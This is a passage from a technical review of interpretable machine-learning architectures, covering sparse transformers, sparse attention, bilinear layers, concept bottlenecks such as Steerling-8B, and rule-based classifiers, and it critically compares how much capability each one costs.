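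The results suggest that the dense model contains corresponding information, but don't show that it uses the same circuit. If bridges worked reliably on large models, a company could deploy the dense model with no loss of capability and use the sparse one to explain it. The main concern would then be whether the explanation accurately describes the dense model. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception or refusing requests.

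### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

The large compute multiplier applies to one way of making a model sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. The paper trains five-layer models on short children's stories. In its main model, each feed-forward layer keeps only the 8 most active of its 8,192 neurons for each token.

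The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. It has to compute every neuron's activation before it can choose the top eight, so its feed-forward layers perform about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's, even if software then skips the inactive neurons. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires only 2.3 times the width, but that figure does not cover the step from a dense model to 64 active neurons.

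In a test of readability, a language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for the dense model of equal loss and 50% for guessing. For a dense model as wide as the sparse one, they were right 67% of the time, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than width.

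Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind individual predictions. In 14 of 15 cases, at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave its answer, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction. In one circuit, 11 neurons account for most of the probability of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", but setting them to zero still left 20% of the original probability. The attention layers have no sparsity constraint, and each neuron can still take input from every dimension of the residual stream.

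Ordinary language models may also be less tangled than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these models' neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train separately to untangle a model's activations.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights of an existing model sparse without retraining it from scratch. The method replaces a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, so information passes through intermediate units that each have few incoming and outgoing connections.

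Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with sparse ones, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained from scratch using the method of Gao and colleagues. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The conversion figure excludes GPT-2's original training data, an omission that is reasonable only if a suitable dense model already exists.

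The converted model keeps about 27 million of its original 85 million weights nonzero. The method has not yet reached the sparsity at which Gao and colleagues found their smallest circuits. On two of four tasks, the converted model and the model trained from scratch had circuits of similar size. On the other two, disabling the circuit found in the model trained from scratch hardly affected that model's performance, so the circuit was a poor explanation of how the model did the task.

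### Sparse attention added after training

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model and removes links between tokens. It adds a gate to every possible link in every attention head. The head's existing query and key determine the probability that the gate opens, and a closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the loss near a chosen limit. The training procedure puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit and less when it is above.

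| Model | Parameters | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss rises by 0.6% for GPT-2 and 2.1% for OLMo, which Draye and colleagues describe as retaining the original loss. With the same exponent of 0.05, these increases correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.1 and 1.5, far below the 100 to 1,000 for sparse weights. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks also stayed close to the original. OLMo was trained here on sequences of 512 tokens, so each head has about 131,000 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier one. Keeping 0.44% of these links leaves about 580, or roughly one per token.

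The remaining links are much easier to follow. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the other tasks, the sparse models need 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

However, an attention link shows only where information moves, not what the information is or what the feed-forward layers do with it. Those layers are as dense as before. To study them, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the feed-forward layers using a small number of active features. When the sparse-attention version of GPT-2 completed the phrase "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried most of the influence of the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original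 model.

This part of the explanation depends on an approximation of the model, and Draye and colleagues lacked the resources to train transcoders for OLMo. They also do not establish how much the method would reduce capability in larger models or on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

### Does a small circuit count as an extracted rule?

The string-closing circuit meets part of the definition of rule extraction, since a person can read it and run it on new strings. However, it covers only one choice between two tokens. Its fidelity is also uncertain, because the circuit search optimizes for correct answers and small size but not directly for agreement with the full model.

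Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori then found four ways in which the circuits could misrepresent the model:

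- The search found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the next word should be "when" if the sentence contains a female name and "is" if it contains a male one. The circuit needed only about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
- In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun. In the extracted circuit, it gave all tokens equal weight, which worked only because the remaining channels hardly responded to anything except names.
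- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the model.
- Some circuits failed on slightly different inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo. Every example used in the search had names of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to Mia's. Many circuits did so and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%.

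The normalization step that also undermined softmax linear units partly explains this. Removing most nodes leaves a weak signal, which the model's final normalization magnifies. When Drori fixed the normalization scale at its full-model value, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages. Using averages might have been more faithful, but it produced circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun.

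Drori's results count against the method of finding circuits but do not show that sparse training itself is a mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own circuits, which do not fully pass a stricter test that replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. The evidence that the bracket-counting circuit is an extracted rule is stronger than for most circuits, because it correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model.

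### Descriptions of single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, find where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python condition that describes those places. For one weight, the condition is that the current token is "import" or "from".

They then test the condition by restoring the weight only where the condition holds. Restoring it there must undo at least 75% of the change in loss, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The condition can hold at no more than half of all positions, which rules out overly broad conditions. The strictest test repeats the measurement on ten new samples of text.

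| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report short descriptions for 12–31% of the weights in sparse models, a more generous figure than the strictest test gives. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the conditions, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

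Descriptions of individual weights can add detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. But most of the descriptions refer only to the current token or one next to it, so they cannot easily express whether a token is inside an open string, which depends on earlier text. They also specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the output, so, like labels on features, they are not extracted rules.

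## Language models with multiplicative layers, discrete codes or named concepts

Sparse training constrains a whole network, but researchers can also replace one component of an ordinary language model, keep everything else the same, and compare the losses. The replacements include multiplicative layers, layers that pass on codes chosen from a list, and layers that pass on named concepts.

### Bilinear layers

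In many recent language models, each feed-forward layer computes two sets of weighted sums of its input, W₁x and W₂x. It applies a nonlinear function σ to one of them and multiplies the results entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ denotes. A further matrix P turns the products into the layer's output:

output = P((W₁x) ⊙ σ(W₂x))

The nonlinearity σ makes a weight's effect depend on the other inputs in a way that is hard to work out from the weights alone, so researchers usually run the model on data and record what happens. A bilinear layer leaves σ out and computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x). Unlike the bilinear recurrences described earlier, it multiplies two functions of the same input and carries nothing from one position to the next.

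Each entry of the product is (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are the matching rows of W₁ and W₂. This equals the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over every pair of inputs i and j, so a table of the numbers wᵢvⱼ determines the entry for every possible input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this table an interaction matrix. They average it with its mirror image, since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, and then split it into eigenvectors. The entry becomes a sum of terms λ(e·x)², where e·x measures how well the input matches a pattern e, and λ is a fixed number for that pattern.

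If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), for example, the entry is x₁x₂. For inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. The eigenvectors give

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

When only one input is 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, so they cancel. When both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on short children's stories. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It activates only when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a feature that favors negative words such as "bad". Two eigenvectors, one with a large positive λ and one with a large negative λ, account for most of this computation. Activations computed from these two alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

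### What leaving out the nonlinearity costs

To measure the loss of capability, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters on the same stories with each of three kinds of feed-forward layer. In ReGLU, σ sets negative values to zero. In SwiGLU, which many current models use, σ is a smooth function with a similar shape.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
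|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's loss is 1.2% higher than SwiGLU's. Assuming an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration of the compute multiplier, the bilinear model would need 27% more compute to match SwiGLU's loss. But when Pearce and colleagues measured the difference directly, SwiGLU needed only 6% fewer passes over the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. The direct measurement is the better estimate for a small model trained several times on the same stories.

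The difference almost disappears when training time is equal, because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient software could change this result, presumably by speeding up the other layers.

They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its σ is x·sigmoid(βx), with β = 1. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and σ is x/2, so the layer is bilinear. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same tokens with its σ unchanged. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they had tried only one schedule.

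These penalties are far smaller than the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that Gao and colleagues estimate for sparse weights. However, Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear models from scratch only up to 335 million parameters and did not measure how the gap changes with scale.

### What the weights reveal

The clearest extracted rule comes from a small image classifier. In a public interpretability challenge, participants had to work out how a network labeled handwritten digits. The correct rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed its weights. The dominant eigenvector matched the hidden picture. Because the match is squared, the picture and its negative both score highly. Together with the learned threshold, this eigenvector gives a complete rule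 that a person can write down, apart from two smaller eigenvectors that seem to overfit the training images. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

In language models, the decomposition has to start from meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues take these from sparse autoencoders, which require data to train, so the analysis no longer uses the weights alone. The choice of autoencoder also affects how simple the layer looks. In their largest model, they approximated each feature with two eigenvectors and measured how well the approximation correlated with the feature's activation. Training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

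The decomposition also covers only one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers produce products of up to four inputs, and six produce products of up to 64. Attention and normalization, which are not bilinear, come between the layers. So although a bilinear language model is easier to inspect than an ordinary one, nobody can read a program for the whole model from its interaction matrices.

### Recurrent language models

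Multiplicative recurrences in language models rarely use the full matrices that make an automaton easy to read. According to *M²RNN*, a recurrence whose input selects a non-diagonal matrix trains stably only if there is a limit on how much each matrix can stretch the state. Many production models combine attention with recurrent layers that need less compute, such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

M²RNN is a recurrent layer that applies a nonlinear function at every step, so its weights can't be read exactly as a weighted automaton. Its designers argue that older nonlinear networks such as the LSTM were poor language models because their states were too small, not because they were nonlinear. M²RNN's state is a matrix, which it updates using the product of two vectors. For example, two vectors with 64 entries each can update a matrix with 4,096 entries. In the experiments, nonlinear networks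 with ordinary vector states scored about 20 points lower than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on tasks that required finding information in a text.

The largest comparison used models with 7 billion parameters that combined attention with recurrent layers. The version with M²RNN layers had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 lower than the version with Gated DeltaNet, with a recurrent state a third of the size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so reducing perplexity from 10 to 9.55, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.046.

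The main drawback is slower training, because the steps of a nonlinear recurrence can't run in parallel. Older designs also wrote results to the graphics chip's main memory and reloaded them at every step. M²RNN uses the hardware better but performs more operations per step. Replacing just one recurrent layer with M²RNN gave similar gains in accuracy and hardly slowed training.

These results show that a more powerful recurrence can improve a language model. They provide little evidence about whether making rules readable reduces capability, because M²RNN was designed for performance and the paper does not list rule extraction among its contributions. The clustering methods that recovered Tomita's grammars worked on networks with a few dozen hidden units at most. Extracting rules from a state with thousands of entries in each of many layers would be much harder, and the attention layers would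 need a separate explanation.

### Discrete codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman proposed codebook features in 2023. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes. At chosen points in the network, the model compares its activation with every code, keeps the few that match best, and passes on their sum instead of the activation. A person can record the positions where each code is active and look for what those positions have in common, or swap one code for another and see how the output changes.

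If a layer could choose only one of 1,000 codes, a table with 1,000 rows could list what follows from each code. Language needs more variety than 1,000 codes allow. A layer that chooses eight codes from a list of 10,000 has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. Its output is still discrete, but there are too many combinations to list in a table, so the design is readable only if each code has much the same effect whichever others accompany it.

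The same count is a reason to expect some loss of capability, because choosing among that many combinations conveys only about 91 bits. An ordinary activation with 1,024 entries of 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, although a model may use only a small part of that. The earlier experiment that reconstructed GPT-4's activations from a few active features is only a rough guide to the size of the loss. Those features could vary in strength, which codes cannot, but nobody retrained GPT-4 to work with the reconstruction.

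### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which use named concepts from the start, whereas discrete codes have no names until someone studies them. One part of the network estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, and a second part predicts the answer from these estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might first estimate wing color and beak shape and then choose the species. If the second part is a weighted sum, a person can read it as a scoring rule.

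The bottleneck can reduce accuracy. If two species differ only in their song and the list of concepts doesn't include song, the model can't tell them apart. Later designs loosened the constraint to recover accuracy or to handle more complicated outputs. Some give each concept a vector instead of one number, while others add unlabeled concepts to carry what the list leaves out.

A model can also get around the bottleneck through leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Suppose the network sets this concept to 0.9 in sports stories about men and 0.8 in those about women. The later part of the network can use the difference. The concept's contribution to the answer is still calculated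 correctly, but the name "sports" only partly describes it. Leakage can therefore make a bottleneck seem to reduce capability less than it would if each concept carried only the information its name describes.

Koh and colleagues kept the second part of the network from learning to use information hidden in the concept estimates by training it on the true concept labels instead. But there are no true labels when the network is in use, so the second part then has to work with estimates, which it never saw in training.

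### The concept module in Steerling-8B

The largest test of named concepts is a model built by Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable language models. The company released it in February 2026 and announced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Almost all the evidence on how the design affects the model's capability comes from Madsen and colleagues, who work for the company.

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its transformer has 32 layers and produces a vector h for each position. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer. Here, a concept module first splits it into three parts:

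h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 labeled concepts. The module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies the activation by the concept's learned vector, and adds up the results. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabeled concepts, whose meanings the model learns in training. The residual, ε, is what remains after subtracting k̂ and û.

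The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token y splits in the same way, where W(y) is the output layer's row of weights for that token:

score(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y)

Each of the first two terms splits further into the contributions of individual concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts can be active at each position.

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that this calculation is exact. It would be exact for any vectors, because ε is defined as the difference, so the three terms would add up to the right score even if k̂ and û were random numbers. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their labels say, and the training is designed to achieve both.

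Guide Labs used a separate model to label the concepts in 11 billion passages of text. The labels mark which concepts appear in a passage, but not at which tokens, so the training objective uses the probability that a concept appears at least once. If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Other terms in the objective train the unlabeled concepts to reconstruct what the labeled ones miss, and discourage the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

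As a guard against leakage, the model at first receives the true labels instead of its own estimates. Madsen and colleagues compared two schedules on a smaller model, one that kept supplying the true labels half the time and one that gradually switched to the model's own estimates. Performance was the same, but the match between the concepts' labels and the words they favored scored about 3.7 out of 5 with the first schedule and only 2.6 with the second, which is consistent with leakage. They used the first schedule for most of Steerling-8B's training. Because a deployed model has to use its own estimates, they phased the labels out in the last 150 billion tokens, and the score did not fall.

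### Removing the residual

With the residual in place, the output layer receives exactly h, as in an ordinary transformer, so no information is lost and the module is not really a bottleneck in the finished model. Any loss of capability must come from the extra computation and from how the training objective shapes h.

Madsen and colleagues tested a true bottleneck by removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the module. The loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the best of four endings, accuracy leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the bottleneck removed nearly half of the model's gain over chance. The researchers kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how this drop in performance would grow with scale.

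This result is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the module's equation has no residual, and only k̂ + û reaches the output. Yet the post reports that the learning curves with and without the module almost overlapped. The two versions differ in other details, such as how they compute the unlabeled concepts, and the later report does not explain the disagreement.

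### Is the cost a fixed offset?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a "small, fixed" offset that does not grow with scale. They trained models of many sizes with and without the module, both as diffusion models and as ordinary next-token models, and included the module's operations in the compute. The table gives the exponent at which the total loss falls with compute and the estimated floor of that loss.

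| Type of model | Exponent without module | Exponent with module | Floor without module | Floor with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

The offset is a shift in the exponents, not a fixed gap in loss, so both the difference and the ratio between the losses change with scale. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of loss with the module to loss without it by about 2% for next-token models and 4% for diffusion models. If this continued, models with the module would eventually outperform ordinary ones.

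Madsen and colleagues don't expect that to happen. They attribute the steeper curves to the size of the concept list, which is the same for every model. The smallest model has 9.2 million parameters in its transformer and another 73.6 million in the module. By Madsen and colleagues' formula for counting operations, the module does nearly twice as much work per token as the transformer in that model, but only about 3% as much in Steerling-8B. This is good evidence that the module's overhead shrinks with scale. But it also makes it hard to isolate the loss that would remain if the module required no computation, which is the quantity of most interest.

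The estimated floors don't answer the question either. The true floor should be the same for both versions, because they learn from the same text and the module with the residual can pass on anything an ordinary model could. The estimates differ by about 0.7 because the data hardly constrain them; for diffusion models with the module, the 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47. Without a reliable floor, we can't tell whether the compute multiplier stays constant or grows without limit.

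In the company's 2025 post, Ismail and colleagues found that the two curves were parallel on a log-log plot of loss against compute, which means the ratio between the losses was constant. If the exponent were 0.05, a model with 2% higher loss would need about 1.5 times as much compute to close the gap at every scale. However, they had only three sizes of each model, and the exponents in the later report are no longer equal.

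The compute ranges tested for the two designs overlap by only a factor of ten, although Madsen and colleagues describe the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. The models without the module used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with it used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. All the runs used the same peak learning rate, so some of the difference between designs may arise because that rate suits one better than the other.

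Steerling-8B used about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. From the smaller models with the module, Madsen and colleagues predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation. But at an exponent of 0.05, a 4% error in loss corresponds to more than a factor of two in compute, so the test could easily miss an increase of that size in the compute needed. More importantly, Guide Labs did not train the same model without the module, and only that comparison would measure the module's effect on performance at this scale.

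The compute figures also leave out the labeling. The model that labeled the passages has about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2% of the compute for training Steerling-8B. Building the list of concepts took additional work.

### Comparison with other models of the same size

Madsen and colleagues compare the model, before training to follow instructions, with six open models on seven benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test common sense, general knowledge and science, and two test mathematics. The table gives average scores in percent.

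| Model | All seven | Five general benchmarks | Two mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 35.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 |

Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for the other six models, a relative difference of about 11%. Madsen and colleagues say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also say Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable budgets, which can only refer to Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the two with lower averages. Its lead over both comes entirely from mathematics, since both are more than two points ahead of it on the five general benchmarks.

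Training data probably explains much of Steerling-8B's lead in mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during the last stage of training, which used far more mathematics and code. The weaker general scores may also have causes unrelated to the module. Guide Labs increased the share of hidden tokens too aggressively during training, and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before later training restored it.

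The most similar model in the table is LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scores about ten points higher on average. After instruction tuning, the gap was 21 points on a set of six benchmarks (33.6% against 54.7%). These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much the module reduces performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and training method.

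### How much passes through the labeled concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction in the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. They calculate this share by taking the absolute size of each of the three terms in a token's score and dividing the sum of the labeled and unlabeled terms by the total.

The figure therefore combines labeled concepts with concepts that began without labels. If the labeled term were 1, the unlabeled term 6 and the residual 1, the result would be 87.5%, although the labeled concepts would contribute only 12.5%. The true labeled share could be much higher, but it can't be determined from the combined figure. One of the company's own tests suggests that the unlabeled part matters a good deal. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the weights of the unlabeled concepts in a smaller model, the combined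 share fell from about 90% to 80%.

The evidence that the labels are accurate is also mixed. A language model rated how well each labeled concept's name fits the words that the concept makes more likely. The average was 3.77 out of 5 for the base model, and such scores improved with scale. The error in detecting concepts was only 0.002, but a low error is easy to achieve because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any one passage. If passages had seven labels each, a model could score about 0.002 by giving every concept the same tiny probability.

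Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts can control the model. After the main stage of training, adding a concept's vector to the model's internal layers brought that concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was worse. Prompting had a higher combined score for concept strength and text quality, at 1.16 out of 2 compared with 1.02 for adding the vector. The final stage of training, which included training the model to respond to added vectors, raised the score for adding the vector to 1.15.

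A commenter on the forum page *Steerling-8B* objects that training the activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. The equation partly answers this objection, because a labeled concept's contribution is part of the score and removing it changes the score by exactly that amount. But the transformer may already have determined the answer by the time it produces h, and the module may then describe the answer's topic but not the reason for it.

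### A list of concepts is not a rule

Suppose the model outputs "olive" and the module shows that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" added 2.1 to that word's score. This identifies one contribution to the output, but a rule would have to specify when the concept becomes active, for example "if the text names a dish from Greece or Italy, activate Mediterranean cuisine". People could then apply the rule to a new text themselves.

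The module contains no such rules. It computes the activations from h, which comes from 32 layers of ordinary attention and feed-forward weights that are as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues describe their method as a guarantee about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

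Only the last step, a weighted sum that turns the activations into scores, qualifies as an extracted rule. The sum matches the network exactly when it includes the residual, but the residual has no description. Without the residual, the sum would be a program made only of concepts, many of them unlabeled. The 87.6% figure does not measure how closely that program would match the network. Predicting the model's answer to a new prompt would still require running the transformer to find out which concepts are active.

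## Benchmarks of rule-based and neurosymbolic layers on tables, images and control

On problems smaller than language modeling, rules can sometimes replace the network. Researchers have tested this on tables of data such as medical records, on small images and on control tasks such as driving a simulated car. Rules that replace the network should be judged by their accuracy and by whether a person can follow them, rather than by their fidelity.

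### Training discrete rules by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but a condition is either part of a rule or not. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) introduced a network that gets around this, the Rule-based Representation Learner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, describe a later version with up to four layers of rules. (This is not the team that extracted automata from recurrent networks.)

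The network first compares each numerical column with randomly chosen thresholds to produce yes-or-no conditions such as "age > 40". Each unit in the next layers is an AND or an OR of conditions or of earlier units. The final layer gives every rule a weight for each class, adds up the weights of the rules that hold, and picks the class with the highest total.

During training, every possible connection has a weight between 0 and 1, and the discrete network includes only those with weights above 0.5. Training also computes a soft version of each unit. For an AND, the soft output is the product of one factor per condition, 1 − w(1 − h), where w is the condition's weight and h is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A condition that holds contributes a factor of 1, and one that fails contributes 1 − w.

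Suppose a rule can use conditions A and B, with weights 0.8 and 0.3, so its discrete version contains only A. On a training example where A holds and B fails, the discrete rule outputs 1, but the correct output is 0. Raising B's weight from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves the discrete output at 1, so that output doesn't show how to change the weight to reduce the error. The soft output is 0.7, and it falls when B's weight rises.

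The training method, gradient grafting, takes the size of the error from the discrete output and the direction of the change from the soft output. With an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1, B's weight rises to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6. At 0.6, B joins the rule, which becomes "A and B" and gives the correct answer.

With many conditions, the product becomes too small to guide training (200 factors of 0.9 multiply to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰), so the network uses a modified function that approaches zero more slowly. The soft version is not needed after training. The training objective scores the discrete rules throughout, whereas Friedman and colleagues' transformer programs could lose most of their accuracy when software made their choices discrete.

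### Accuracy on 14 datasets

Wang and colleagues compared the rule learner with 14 other models on 14 datasets of 178 to 102,944 rows. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the rule learner, a single decision tree, an ordinary neural network and XGBoost. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the ones before it, producing a model too complex to read.

| Dataset | Rule learner | Single tree | Neural network | XGBoost |
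|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Bank marketing | 77.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Chess positions | 89.7 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 90.0 |
| Letter recognition | 96.1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Fashion images | 89.6 | 79.6 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 83.8 | 87.0 |

The rule learner scored at least as high as the neural network on every dataset and never trailed XGBoost by more than about 0.4 points. On this evidence, discrete rules do not reduce capability on tables. However, the researchers were testing their own method. Three of the datasets also consist of positions from chess, Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, whose labels follow from the rules of the game and so suit a model made of logic.

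The comparison also sets no strict limit on length, since a layer could have up to 2,048 units. A strong penalty on the weights leaves only a few rules, while a weak one leaves many that each adjust the answer slightly, which makes the model more accurate but harder to read.

In one case, six rules predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an F1 score of 0.87. One rule applies when a brain-scan signal is above 1.222 and entorhinal cortex volume is at most 3,874. It adds 0.80 to the score for Alzheimer's and subtracts 0.24 from the score for no Alzheimer's. Another, based on two cognitive assessments, adds 0.74 to the first score and subtracts 0.51 from the second. A doctor could add these up by hand. A patient who meets only these two rules scores 1.94 for Alzheimer's, including a constant of 0.40, and −0.75 for no Alzheimer's.

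### Larger comparisons on tables

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by David Hand in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model has an error of 10% where guessing has 30%, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's power has an error of 12%.

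Many recent readable models are additive. They fit a separate curve to each column and add up the values, so a person can inspect one curve at a time. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tables, though readable models may still do worse on some datasets.

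Additive models should perform worse when the answer depends on how columns combine. Suppose the task is to detect when exactly one of two yes-or-no conditions holds. In an additive model, the scores for "both" and "neither" always add up to the same total as the scores for the two "exactly one" cases, so the model can't score both "exactly one" cases higher than the other two. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by complicated interactions but stay competitive with neural networks on tables generally, particularly small ones. Explainable boosting machines, a popular kind of additive model, can include selected pairs of columns, which solves this example but not one that depends on three columns at once.

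*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly outperformed linear models at predicting numbers, but most methods scored similarly at choosing between two classes. Methods that search for especially short models took significantly longer to train. The study includes no opaque models, so it doesn't measure whether readability reduces capability, but it shows that linear models are poor representatives of readable models in general.

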